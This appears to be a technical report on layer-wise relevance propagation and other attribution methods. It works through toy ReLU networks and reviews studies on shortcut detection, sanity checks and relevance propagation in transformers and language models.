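The equality has one more exception, which affects the comparison of networks A and B. At (1, 1), B's hidden units contribute 2 and −2, so the output is 0 and the basic rule has to divide 0 by 0. Programs usually add a tiny number to the denominator, as Montavon's guide does, which makes every relevance 0. Gradient times input instead gives −1 for each of B's inputs. For network A, both methods give 0 and 0 at (1, 1). On the other three binary inputs, the relevances of A and B are identical. Although LRP uses the weights, a standard program would therefore return the same relevance maps on all four training inputs for a network that subtracts its inputs and one that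 adds them. Telling them apart would require using gradient times input at (1, 1) or applying LRP to another input, such as (2, 1).

### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients averages the slopes along a straight line from a baseline x′, which the user chooses, to the actual input x:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i)·(average slope of f with respect to x_i along the line)

These attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. It resembles conservation, except that none of the total is assigned to the biases. For network B at (2, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), the slopes are 1 over the first third of the line and −1 over the rest, so each averages −1/3. The attributions are therefore −2/3 and −1/3, which add up to the output of −1.

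| Method | A at (1, 0) | A at (2, 1) | B at (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1, −1 | 1, −1 | −1, −1 |
| LRP, basic rule | 1, 0 | 2, −1 | −2, −1, and +2 for the bias |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 1, 0 | 2, −1 | −0.67, −0.33 |

For network A, Integrated Gradients and the basic rule agree because the same hidden unit is active all the way from (0, 0) to each input, so the slopes never change. In network B, the second hidden unit switches on partway, but the basic rule applies the final slopes to the whole distance, and the bias's share makes up the difference.

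Programs estimate the average by calculating the gradient at many points along the line, whereas LRP needs about as much computation as a single gradient. Samek and colleagues report that LRP can produce hundreds of explanations per second.

Integrated Gradients requires the user to choose a baseline explicitly, and the choice matters as much as it did for KernelSHAP. For network A at (1, 0), Integrated Gradients gives the same attributions as KernelSHAP under each of the baselines (0, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1). With LRP, the corresponding choice lies in the propagation rule and the input coding, where a reader is less likely to notice it.

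## What have relevance maps revealed, and do they reflect the network's computation?

A relevance map can be useful even when people disagree about which propagation rule is right. If the map of a correct prediction highlights something unrelated to the answer, an investigator can change that part of the image and see whether the prediction changes. Researchers have found faults in several well-known models this way. There is more dispute about whether the maps correctly describe a network's computation, and the answer depends a good deal on the rule.

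### The horse classifier

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes. The Fisher vector classifier is an older design that feeds statistics about small patches of the image into a linear model. It isn't a neural network, but LRP has rules for it too. The two were about equally good at recognising horses, with an average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier. Average precision measures how well a model ranks the right images above the wrong ones.

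For one horse photograph, the network's relevance fell on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's was concentrated on a copyright tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse images had such a tag because they came from the same horse-themed website, and researchers had used the benchmark for years without noticing the tags.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the images. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. The relevance in the corner vanished, and the rest of the map stayed the same. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the classifier labelled it a horse. Removing the tag made almost no difference to the neural network. The edits are much stronger evidence than the map because they show that the tag changed the prediction, but nobody had thought to try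 them before seeing the map.

Researchers call this kind of fault a Clever Hans effect. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans, a horse that seemed to understand questions, was reading the faces of the people who asked them. The Fisher vector classifier also recognised boats mainly by the water below them, and it labelled a shipwreck on dry land as an aeroplane.

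### Finding such cases among thousands of maps

Nobody can inspect every map for a large dataset. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar maps so that a person only has to look at a few examples from each group:

1. Compute an LRP map for every image of a class.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size, such as 20 by 20.
3. Link each map to the maps most similar to it.
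4. Use the pattern of links to work out how many groups there are, and which maps belong to each.

Step 4 uses the eigenvalues of a matrix with each map's number of links on the diagonal and −1 wherever two maps are linked. The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of completely separate groups. For instance, four maps linked in two pairs give the eigenvalues 0, 0, 2 and 2. Real groups usually overlap a little, so a few eigenvalues near 0 followed by a jump suggest distinct groups.

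SpRAy found four groups among the Fisher vector classifier's relevance maps for horses. Maps in one group highlighted a horse and rider, and those in another highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment. The other two groups highlighted the tag, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones. A person still had to work out what the maps in each group had in common and decide which groups were faults.

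SpRAy also exposed a fault in the neural network that the researchers had missed when they looked through its relevance maps by hand. The network needed square images, so their software padded the others by copying pixels from the image's edge. For aeroplanes, this usually produced plain blue strips, which the network had learned to count as evidence of an aeroplane. Every other way of making the images square lowered the average aeroplane score, and padding with random noise lowered it most. However, the network did not depend mainly on the strips.

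Maps can also show how a network's behaviour develops. Lapuschkin and colleagues followed networks as they learned the video game Breakout, in which a player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks. Relevance became concentrated on the ball first and then on the paddle. Later it shifted to the edges of the wall, as the networks learned to dig a tunnel there and send the ball behind the bricks. Gradient-based maps assigned no relevance to the tunnel.

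### The same fault in models trained without labels

Many image classifiers are now built on a model that someone else trained without labels for the task, and they can inherit its faults. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues looked for such faults in several popular models. A journal published the work as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (2025).

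These models turn each image into a list of numbers, and two images count as similar if their lists are similar. Kauffmann and colleagues explained this similarity with BiLRP, which runs LRP for each number in both lists and multiplies the resulting maps. The result shows which pairs of regions, one from each image, made the images count as similar.

Kauffmann and colleagues used one of the models, the medical-image model PubMedCLIP, to build a COVID-19 classifier from two collections of chest X-rays, only one of which contained COVID cases. Its overall accuracy was 88.6% with both classes weighted equally, but in the collection with COVID cases it misclassified 40% of the negative X-rays as positive. BiLRP showed that PubMedCLIP treated pairs of positive X-rays as similar because both had text printed on them. According to BIFOLD's *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through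 commonly used machine learning models*, PubMedCLIP inherited this reliance on text from CLIP, the general model it was built on.

They measured how much the shortcuts reduced accuracy on everyday photographs. CLIP matched two pictures of garbage trucks by a logo in the corner. In pictures of fish, all the models trained without labels responded to the people and hardly at all to the fish. The last column below gives the accuracy on images where the shortcut no longer predicts the answer, either because every image has the logo or because every image contains a person.

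| Model and task | Shortcut | Original images | Shortcut made useless |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, types of truck | Logo | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| SimCLR, types of fish | People | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| BarlowTwins, types of fish | People | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Trained with labels, types of truck | – | 83.8% | 83.2% |
| Trained with labels, types of fish | – | 86.2% | 84.2% |

The researchers then removed the parts of an early CLIP layer that responded most to text, and CLIP's accuracy on the trucks with logos returned to 85.0%. This is good evidence that BiLRP had identified the right cause. The researchers blame the training methods more than the data. For example, CLIP learns to match images with captions, and text or a face often helps with that.

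LRP revealed a different shortcut in a model that detects manufacturing defects by comparing a product's photograph with photographs of faultless products. Much of the model's score came from very fine detail in the background. When the researchers switched to a better method of shrinking the photographs, which smooths out such detail, the share of defects the model missed rose from 4% to 26%. Blurring the input nearly eliminated this increase. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already found that every detector it examined used faulty reasoning in at least some cases.

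### What the network recognised, as well as where

An ordinary relevance map does not show what the network recognised at a location. Relevance on a bird's head, for example, could be due to the colour of its eye or the shape. The map also adds up the relevance that reaches a pixel by different routes. In network B at (1, 1), the hidden units contribute 2 and −2 to the output. If LRP starts from those contributions, each input receives +1 through the first unit and −2 through the second, whose bias receives +2. The map shows only the total for each input, −1.

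*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) presents concept relevance propagation (CRP), which separates these routes. CRP runs LRP as usual down to a chosen layer, sets the relevance of every unit there to 0 except the one of interest, and continues to the input. For network B, it would give one map of +1 and +1 and another of −2 and −2.

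Achtibat and colleagues find out what a unit responds to by collecting the images in which it received the most relevance. Researchers more often collect the images that activate a unit most strongly, but an active unit may count for or against a class. Achtibat and colleagues found several filters (units that detect the same pattern anywhere in an image) that responded to buttons. Filters for round buttons had positive relevance for "remote control" and negative relevance for "laptop", while a filter for keyboard keys had roughly the opposite relevance for each class.

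For a photograph of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, the ordinary relevance map highlighted the head. CRP showed that the most relevant feature was the dotted pattern of the plumage, followed by features such as a red spot and black eyes. The researchers named these features by interpreting example images, and another person might name them differently.

They also found a watermark that helped a network recognise safes. When they switched off the 20 filters most relevant to it, the network became less confident but still recognised the safe, so the watermark was not decisive. One of those filters also responded to watermarks on pictures of whistles, mops and can openers. But it detected legitimate features too, such as a puma's whiskers and the threads of a spider's web, so deleting it could harm other predictions. An ordinary relevance map would have shown the watermark but not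 the filter's other uses.

### The deletion test

These cases show that some maps pointed to something real. They don't show how often maps are right, because people publish the striking cases. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, proposed a test that can compare methods over thousands of images. It is also known as pixel flipping. The investigator replaces the most relevant region of the image with random pixels, records the class score, and continues with the next most relevant region. The faster the score falls, the better the map. The measure is

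AOPC = (1 / (L + 1))·Σ_k [f(x) − f(x_k)]

where x_k is the image after k replacements, k runs from 0 to L, and the result is an average over all images. Suppose a score starts at 10 and one map's order takes it to 6, 5 and 5. The AOPC is (0 + 4 + 5 + 5)/4 = 3.5. An order that takes it to 9, 8 and 5 gets 2, although the final score is the same.

Samek and colleagues used 5,040 images from each of three datasets and replaced up to 100 small squares per image, covering 15.7% of it. LRP had the highest AOPC on all three datasets, and the epsilon rule scored slightly higher than the alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1. Deconvolution, an older method that discards negative signals during the backward pass, came second. Maps based on the size of the gradient came third, and on one dataset they did worse than replacing squares in random order. The methods compared with LRP were fairly weak, and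 Integrated Gradients did not exist yet.

The main objection to the test is that its squares of random pixels make the images unlike those the network was trained on. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, point out that a network may be unreliable on such images. The score could fall because the image is unusual rather than because the evidence for the class is gone. A method called ROAR addresses this by deleting the same regions from the training images and retraining the network. By that measure, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation both did worse than a random order. However, retraining produces a different network, which may have learned to use whatever evidence was left.

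*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) used a milder version of the test, replacing regions with a blurred copy of the same image. Several LRP variants still clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, so their advantage does not depend on using random squares as the replacement.

The deletion test can also penalise a correct map. At (2, 1), the basic rule assigns the most relevance to x1 in network A, yet setting x1 to 0 leaves the output unchanged. The rule has divided the score as intended, but the test measures how well the map predicts the effect of removing an input.

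Guided Backpropagation also did well in the blurred version, even though its maps hardly depend on the network's last layer. A good deletion score is therefore weak evidence that a map reflects the network's whole computation.

### Randomising the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) kept the image the same and randomised the network's weights, either one layer at a time or cumulatively. They then compared the new maps with the originals. The weights contain what the network learned in training, so a map that explains the network ought to change when they become random. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative signals when computing the gradient, failed the test because its maps barely changed.

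Sixt and colleagues found the same problem in several versions of LRP and explained why. With α = 1 and β = 0, each unit passes only positive shares to the units below. Suppose every layer has two units. The first passes 70% of its relevance to the first unit below and 30% to the second, and the second passes 40% and 60%.

| Layers passed | All relevance starts on the first unit | All relevance starts on the second unit |
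|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.40, 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.61, 0.39 | 0.52, 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.583, 0.417 | 0.556, 0.444 |

Each layer reduces the difference between the two columns to 30% of its previous size, so after ten layers it is about 0.000006. If the two units at the top were the scores for "cat" and "dog", their maps would be practically identical. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, any long chain of non-negative shares converges in this way. The later layers can then change the map's strength but not its pattern.

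In the image classifier VGG-16, layer-wise relevance propagation with α = 1 and β = 0 produced almost the same map for "Persian cat" as for "King Charles spaniel" on the same photograph. Researchers could easily overlook this problem because images in common benchmarks usually contain a single class of object. The result also casts doubt on the advice of Samek, Arras and colleagues to start with this rule in every hidden layer of an unfamiliar network.

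Negative shares can keep the maps distinct, but the maps also converged under the common setting of α = 2 and β = 1. They did not converge under the basic rule, as expected from its equivalence to gradient times input. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) similarly reports that methods which leave the gradient unmodified are sensitive to randomisation.

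Binder and colleagues, several of whom helped to invent LRP, reply that the randomisation test is itself misleading. One of their arguments concerns how it compares maps. The usual measure, structural similarity, includes the factor

(2·σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. If a method produces nothing but noise, the covariance is about 0 and so is the factor. The test then counts the maps as completely different, and the noise gets an excellent score. The test therefore favours noisy methods, including those based on the gradient.

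Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should keep some of its pattern when the upper layers are randomised. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, nothing in the upper layers can make it relevant, whether their weights are trained or random. They kept the first 12 layers of VGG-16 and randomised the rest. Lakes and grass stayed irrelevant, while outlines and facial features stayed relevant. The map of the activations at layer 12 already had much of this pattern. In ResNet-34, whose connections can bypass a layer, randomising a single layer left many class scores similar, so the explanations should have stayed similar too.

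Other researchers have found that the outcome of sanity checks depends on the task. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), the networks had to classify one of several objects in an image, and both Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient passed the checks.

| Study | LRP rules | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Samek and colleagues | Epsilon; α = 2, β = 1 | Better than deconvolution and the gradient in the deletion test |
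| Sixt and colleagues | Basic rule | Maps depend on the later layers |
| Sixt and colleagues | α = 1, β = 0; α = 2, β = 1 | Maps nearly ignore the later layers |
| Sixt and colleagues | α = 5, β = 4 | Less convergence in VGG-16, but considerable convergence in ResNet-50 |
| Sixt and colleagues | Basic rule in dense layers, alpha-beta in convolutional layers | Later layers change the broad distribution of relevance in VGG-16 but not the detail; ResNet-50 still converges |
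| Binder and colleagues | Basic rule in dense layers, gamma in convolutional layers | Some of the pattern survives randomisation, as they say it should |

The reply makes a good case against ranking methods by this test, but it doesn't answer the criticism of rules that keep only positive contributions. Sixt and colleagues' proof does not depend on the similarity measure, and their cat and dog maps came from a trained network with no random weights. A combination with the gamma rule is easier to defend, although the gamma rule approaches the positive-only rule when γ is very large.

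The convergence also affects the aeroplane finding, because Lapuschkin and colleagues used α = 2 and β = 1 throughout their neural network, so the relevance on the blue strips might have come largely from the lower layers. The evidence that the strips affected the aeroplane score comes from the experiment with other ways of filling the gaps.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that maps from such modified rules represent the information from the input that the network used, rather than a score for each input. If so, they might still help someone notice a watermark, but they would not measure how much it contributed.

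### Should equal networks get equal maps?

Sundararajan and colleagues (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, require attribution methods to satisfy *implementation invariance*, which means that two networks with the same output for every input should get the same attributions. Otherwise, according to *Explainable Deep Learning*, the scores may be sensitive to irrelevant aspects of a model. LRP in general does not meet this requirement, but Integrated Gradients does because it depends only on the function's gradients.

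The formula 2·ReLU(x1 − x2) − x1 + x2, which matches network A everywhere, shows the problem. One can build it as a network with a single hidden unit and direct connections from the inputs to the output. At (2, 1), where both networks return 1, the relevances are:

| Rule | Network A: x1, x2 | Equivalent network: x1, x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 2, −1 | 2, −1 |
| α = 1, β = 0 | 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.33 |

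The basic rule passes because it equals gradient times input in ReLU networks. The positive-only rule fails because it gives x2 credit for a direct connection with a positive weight in the second network. The criticism therefore applies to only some LRP rules.

Networks A and B both return 0 at (1, 1), but their relevance maps differ. A has no relevance to distribute because both of its hidden units are off. For B, LRP assigns −1 to each input and +2 to the bias when it starts from the hidden units' contributions. This is not another violation of implementation invariance, which requires matching maps only when two networks agree on every input. At (0.5, 0.5), for example, A returns 0 and B returns 1. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of (0.5, 0.5) also produces different maps at (1, 1), assigning 0 to each input for A and −0.5 to each input for B.

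The difference at (1, 1) reflects the two computations. B's inputs raise the sum enough for the penalty to apply, while A's inputs cancel before they reach the output. But A's two relevance scores of zero do not mean that it ignores its inputs, since changing either input to 0 would raise the output to 1.

Whether invariance is desirable depends on what the explanation is for. It makes sense for a bank that rewrites its scoring network without changing any score, because applicants should not then be given different reasons. Someone can also alter a model so that its maps change greatly while its outputs stay nearly the same, which is a reason for auditors not to rely on maps alone. Someone who plans to modify a hidden unit needs to know how the network is built, but they could not learn from the 0.67 and 0.33 in the table that the second network has direct connections. The relevance of the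 hidden units is more useful to them than a map of the inputs.

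## How is relevance propagation applied to transformers?

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which contain two kinds of operation that the basic LRP rule does not cover. Attention multiplies two numbers that both depend on the input, and normalisation divides by a number that depends on the input. In networks A and B, by contrast, a unit multiplies its inputs only by fixed weights.

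A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token by a list of numbers called a vector. *Attention* lets a token take in information from other tokens. The model computes a query, a key and a value for every token. Matching one token's query with another's key gives a raw score, and softmax turns the raw scores into attention weights that add up to 1. The output is the weighted sum of the values:

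o = p1·v1 + p2·v2 + … + pn·vn

*Layer normalisation* (LayerNorm) keeps activations at a steady scale:

y_i = (x_i − mean) / √(variance + ε)

where the mean and variance are those of the activations, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

Gradient times input equals the basic rule in ReLU networks, but *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) showed that it breaks conservation when applied to transformers. In the product 0.75·4 = 3, for example, the gradient with respect to each factor is the other factor, so both receive a relevance of 3, and the total is twice the output.

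LayerNorm has the opposite problem, letting almost no relevance through. It turns the activations 3 and 1 into about 1 and −1, and does the same to 6 and 2. Because scaling the activations barely changes the output, relevance computed as each activation times its slope sums to almost zero. The share that gets through is 1 − variance/(variance + ε), which is about a millionth when the variance is 1 and ε is 0.000001. In a transformer that classified handwritten digits, Ali and colleagues found that the summed relevance was almost anticorrelated with the score it should have equaled.

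### Holding the weights constant

Their solution is to run the network, then treat the attention weights and LayerNorm's denominator as constants. Attention becomes a sum with fixed weights, LayerNorm becomes linear, and the basic rule works again. For attention it reads

R(x_i) = Σ_j (x_i·p_ij / Σ_k x_k·p_kj)·R(y_j)

where p_ij is the weight that output j gives to token i. A programmer only has to stop the software from computing slopes through the frozen quantities, then ask for gradient times input.

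Ali and colleagues tested this by starting with a blank text and restoring the most relevant tokens first. The score is higher when the model's confidence in the right class rises sooner. On a set of short film reviews, gradient times input scored 0.847. Freezing the attention weights raised this to 0.855, freezing LayerNorm's denominator raised it to 0.907, and doing both gave 0.908. Freezing LayerNorm's denominator accounted for most of the gain on all nine datasets, and on longer film reviews, freezing only the attention weights made the score slightly worse.

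Freezing the attention weights means that the queries and keys that set them receive no relevance. If a word matters only because it changes where other tokens attend, the relevance map will not show that effect.

### Dividing relevance between the factors

Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, let relevance flow through the attention weights as well. Their method has these rules:

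- *Products.* Each of N multiplied factors gets 1/N of the relevance, which is also its Shapley value with a baseline of zero. In attention, each term p_i·v_i first gets its share of the output's relevance, and then the weight and the value get half each.
- *Softmax.* If z_i is a raw score and p_i the resulting weight, R(z_i) = z_i·(R(p_i) − p_i·Σ_j R(p_j)).
- *Normalisation.* Relevance passes through the division unchanged. This matches the frozen denominator, but Achtibat and colleagues derive it from a Taylor expansion around zero.
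- *Activation functions.* Relevance again passes through unchanged. Early versions of LRP for transformers left this step out, according to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025).

Suppose a token attends to two others with raw scores of 1.10 and 0, which softmax turns into weights of 0.75 and 0.25. If the values are 4 and 8, the output is 3 + 2 = 5.

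| Method | Value 1 | Value 2 | Raw score 1 | Raw score 2 | Unassigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant attention weights | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AttnLRP | 1.5 | 1 | −0.41 | 0 | 2.91 |

The negative share makes sense, because attending more to the token with value 4 would pull the output below 5. The remaining 2.91 goes to a hidden bias. Achtibat and colleagues argue that part of softmax's output does not come from the raw scores, because softmax returns equal weights even when every score is 0.

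The softmax rule still depends on how the scores are coded. Adding 1 to both raw scores leaves the attention weights, and therefore the output, unchanged, but it changes the relevance of the raw scores from −0.41 and 0 to −0.79 and 0.38.

Achtibat and colleagues compared methods by running the deletion test twice, removing the most relevant parts of the input first in one run and the least relevant first in the other. The first three columns below show the area between the two curves, where larger is better. The last two show the share of questions for which the most relevant token was inside the correct answer. "Gradient-weighted rollout" combines attention weights from all layers with their gradients.

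| Method | Vision transformer, ImageNet | LLaMA 2 7B, film reviews | LLaMA 2 7B, Wikipedia | Mixtral 8x7B, questions | Flan-T5-XL, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Constant attention weights | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
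| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

AttnLRP scored best or tied for best in every comparison, but not all of its advantage came from the new attention rules. On the vision transformer, AttnLRP also used the gamma rule. When Achtibat and colleagues applied the gamma rule to the older method too, its score rose from 2.53 to 6.06, nearly the same as AttnLRP's. They acknowledge that the question-answering columns measure plausibility, since a model may rely on words outside the answer.

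Relevance propagation has a clearer advantage in speed, especially on long texts, because removing tokens one at a time requires running the model once per token. KernelSHAP was too slow for Achtibat and colleagues to run on the language models.

### A different test, a different winner

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) objects to both the product rule and the softmax rule. Its example for products is 2·3·4 = 24. If a program computes 2·3 first, equal splitting gives the 4 a relevance of 12 and the 2 and 3 a relevance of 6 each. If it computes 3·4 first, the 2 gets 12 and the others get 6 each. The product rule therefore violates implementation invariance, because the relevances change with the order of multiplication even though the function is the same.

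Standard attention has a softmax between its two multiplications, so they can't be regrouped. Some faster variants leave the softmax out. You et al. built two such networks that had identical weights and outputs but did the multiplications in a different order. AttnLRP's attributions for the two networks had a correlation of only 0.79.

For the softmax rule, relevance was compared with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when one token is masked. The model was BERT, an older language model, trained to classify film reviews.

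| Reviews | Measure | Constant attention weights | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short (SST) | Correlation with leave-one-out | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Short (SST) | Gap between removal orders | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Long (IMDB) | Correlation with leave-one-out | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Long (IMDB) | Gap between removal orders | 6.75 | 6.36 |

On the short reviews, the method that ignores the softmax agrees much better with leave-one-out, but AttnLRP does slightly better when tokens are removed one after another. On the long reviews, the two are close on both measures. This is decent evidence that the softmax rule adds error in BERT, mostly in the middle and later layers, where skipping it helped most. It doesn't show which method is more faithful, because a token's correct share of the score need not match the effect of removing that token.

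### Relevance for word order

Attention by itself ignores word order, so a transformer has to add information about each token's position. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier methods never assigned relevance to this information. In older models, the input is the sum of a word vector E and a position vector P. Their rule gives the position its proportional share:

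R(P) = P·R(z) / (P + E + ε)

where z = P + E. If a component gets 2 from the word and 1 from the position, and has a relevance of 3, the position receives 1. A method that reports only the word's share loses a third of the relevance.

Most recent models instead rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. Bakish and colleagues treat the rotation as another factor in a product and give it half the relevance of the rotated query and half that of the rotated key, separately in each layer. They then add each token's word and position scores, keeping only positive contributions, so the final map cannot show that a token counted against the answer.

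Adding positional relevance to AttnLRP usually helped, though often not by much. On LLaMA 3 8B, the score for restoring tokens in order of relevance rose from 0.365 to 0.377 for multiple-choice questions and from 0.559 to 0.562 for predicting the next token. The largest gain was on Tiny-LLaMA, where one error measure fell 39%, from 8.07 to 4.92. Bakish and colleagues quote a 51% drop, which matches the variant that used positional relevance alone. When tokens were removed instead of restored, adding positional relevance slightly raised Tiny-LLaMA's error, from 4.03 to 4.08.

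Surprisingly, positional relevance alone did about as well as AttnLRP in many of these tests. This may be because the rotation's relevance comes from the queries and keys at that position, so it also reflects how much the token mattered to attention. If so, reading the score as the importance of word order would be misleading. In images, the positional maps covered whole animals, while AttnLRP picked out scattered patches. The positional maps look better to a person, but they may not be more accurate, since a network may well recognise a bird from a few patches.

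### One rule for each operation

AttnLRP's software needs a modified copy of every architecture it supports. DynamicLRP, by Lee and Millan Arias, avoids this by working on the computation graph, the record of additions, multiplications and other operations that programming libraries keep to calculate gradients. It has rules for 47 operations, and models that use only these operations need no further code.

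The graph doesn't store everything LRP needs. The derivative of a + b is 1 with respect to both a and b, so the library discards the two values, but LRP uses them to divide relevance between a and b. DynamicLRP creates a placeholder, called a promise, and continues down the graph until it finds stored values from which it can recompute a and b. It then completes the postponed division.

Lee and Millan Arias checked 15 text, image and sound models and had rules for 31,440 of the 31,465 operations in the models' computation graphs. They call their method model-agnostic because it works on any architecture, but it is model-specific in this report's sense because it requires access to the network's internals.

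Coverage also doesn't guarantee that the rules are faithful. On a vision transformer, DynamicLRP and AttnLRP both scored 1.46 for the area between removal curves, but Lee and Millan Arias skipped the softmax in that test, so the tie isn't evidence for AttnLRP's softmax rule. You et al. instead suggest propagating relevance through larger blocks of attention at once, so that the result depends less on how a programmer arranged the operations inside them.

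### Estimating the effect of a swap

Researchers often study the inside of a language model with *activation patching*. They run the model on two prompts, copy one component's activation from the second run into the first, and measure how the output changes. This intervenes on the model directly, but it takes a separate run for every component. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects at once by multiplying each change in activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation.

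Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, replace the slope with a coefficient from LRP, namely a component's relevance divided by its activation:

estimated effect = (activation in second run − activation in first run)·coefficient

The estimate still needs only two forward passes and one backward pass. In a plain ReLU network with the basic rule, the coefficient would equal the slope, so the estimate would not change. The benefit comes from components such as LayerNorm.

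For example, LayerNorm turns the activations 3 and 1 into 1 and −1. If patching swaps them to 1 and 3, the first output falls from 1 to −1. That output's slopes at (3, 1) are practically 0, so attribution patching predicts no change. With the denominator held constant, the slopes are 0.5 and −0.5, and the predicted change is −2·0.5 − 2·0.5 = −2. The prediction is exact here because swapping the activations does not change their variance.

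Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used 100 pairs of prompts such as "Then, Anna and Tom went to the shop. Tom gave a book to", where the model should answer "Anna". The second prompt in each pair swapped the roles of the two names. The table shows how well each estimate correlates with real activation patching, with the gradient estimate first and RelP second. The residual stream is the running total that every layer adds its output to, and the feed-forward layers are the ordinary layers between attention steps.

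| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | Feed-forward outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.20 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.67 / 0.88 | 0.96 / 0.98 | 0.55 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.96 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.73 / 0.90 | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.51 / 0.97 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 / 0.87 | 0.88 / 0.90 | 0.50 / 0.95 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.68 / 0.92 | 0.93 / 0.97 | 0.72 / 0.98 |
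| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.62 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.95 |

RelP was closer to real patching in 23 of the 24 comparisons. This is some of the best evidence for LRP in language models, because it compares RelP with an intervention rather than with another map. But the agreement was much weaker in Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, so it is unclear how well RelP would work on models many times larger. The prompts also all came from three sentence templates. None of these experiments used a special rule for attention, which fits the earlier finding that normalisation causes most of the problems.

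### Findings with and without an intervention

Some published uses of LRP on transformers rely on the relevance scores alone. Ali and colleagues examined a film-review classifier for bias by ranking names by relevance. Western male names such as "lee" and "barry" pushed predictions most strongly towards positive, while "chan" and "castro" pushed them towards negative. Ali and colleagues chose this method partly because inserting names into artificial sentences could produce off-distribution inputs. That is a fair concern, but they could easily have checked the result by replacing "chan" with "lee" in real reviews.

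*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses relevance in a forecasting model as a quick substitute for the average squared slope with respect to each input. Relevance also depends on the size of the input, so the two measures could rank inputs differently if the inputs' scales differ.

Achtibat and colleagues changed the activations of neurons in the small language model Phi-1.5. The model completed "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic", and they used AttnLRP to find a neuron that responds to text about cold. When they switched it off and strongly amplified a neuron for sweets, the model wrote about a candy store instead. This confirms that the neurons can affect the output, but it is weaker evidence that the cold neuron contributed to the original answer, because amplifying the sweets neuron alone might have had the same result.

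*CRANE* (Le and Li, 2026) describes a larger experiment to find neurons that serve one language. Le and Li computed neurons' relevance in LLaMA 2 7B for English, Chinese and Vietnamese texts, and chose neurons whose relevance was unusually concentrated in a few examples of one language. They then switched those neurons off and gave the model a multiple-choice test in each language.

| Neurons switched off | English | Chinese | Vietnamese |
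|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 34.7% | 37.2% |
| Vietnamese set | 35.2% | 28.2% | 22.3% |
| Random, as many as the Vietnamese set | 44.9% | 32.7% | 36.0% |
| Chinese set | 43.7% | 33.1% | 33.4% |
| Random, as many as the Chinese set | 43.8% | 31.7% | 36.0% |

The model clearly relies on the Vietnamese set. Switching it off lowered scores far more than switching off random neurons did, while switching off neurons that another method chose by their activations changed no score by more than 1.2 points. The evidence that the set is specific to Vietnamese is weaker, because switching it off also removed about half of the model's advantage over guessing (25%, with four options per question) in English and two thirds of it in Chinese. Switching off the Chinese set lowered the Chinese score less than switching off random neurons did, and it lowered the Vietnamese score more than the Chinese one.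 These figures don't support the consistent pattern across languages that Le and Li describe.

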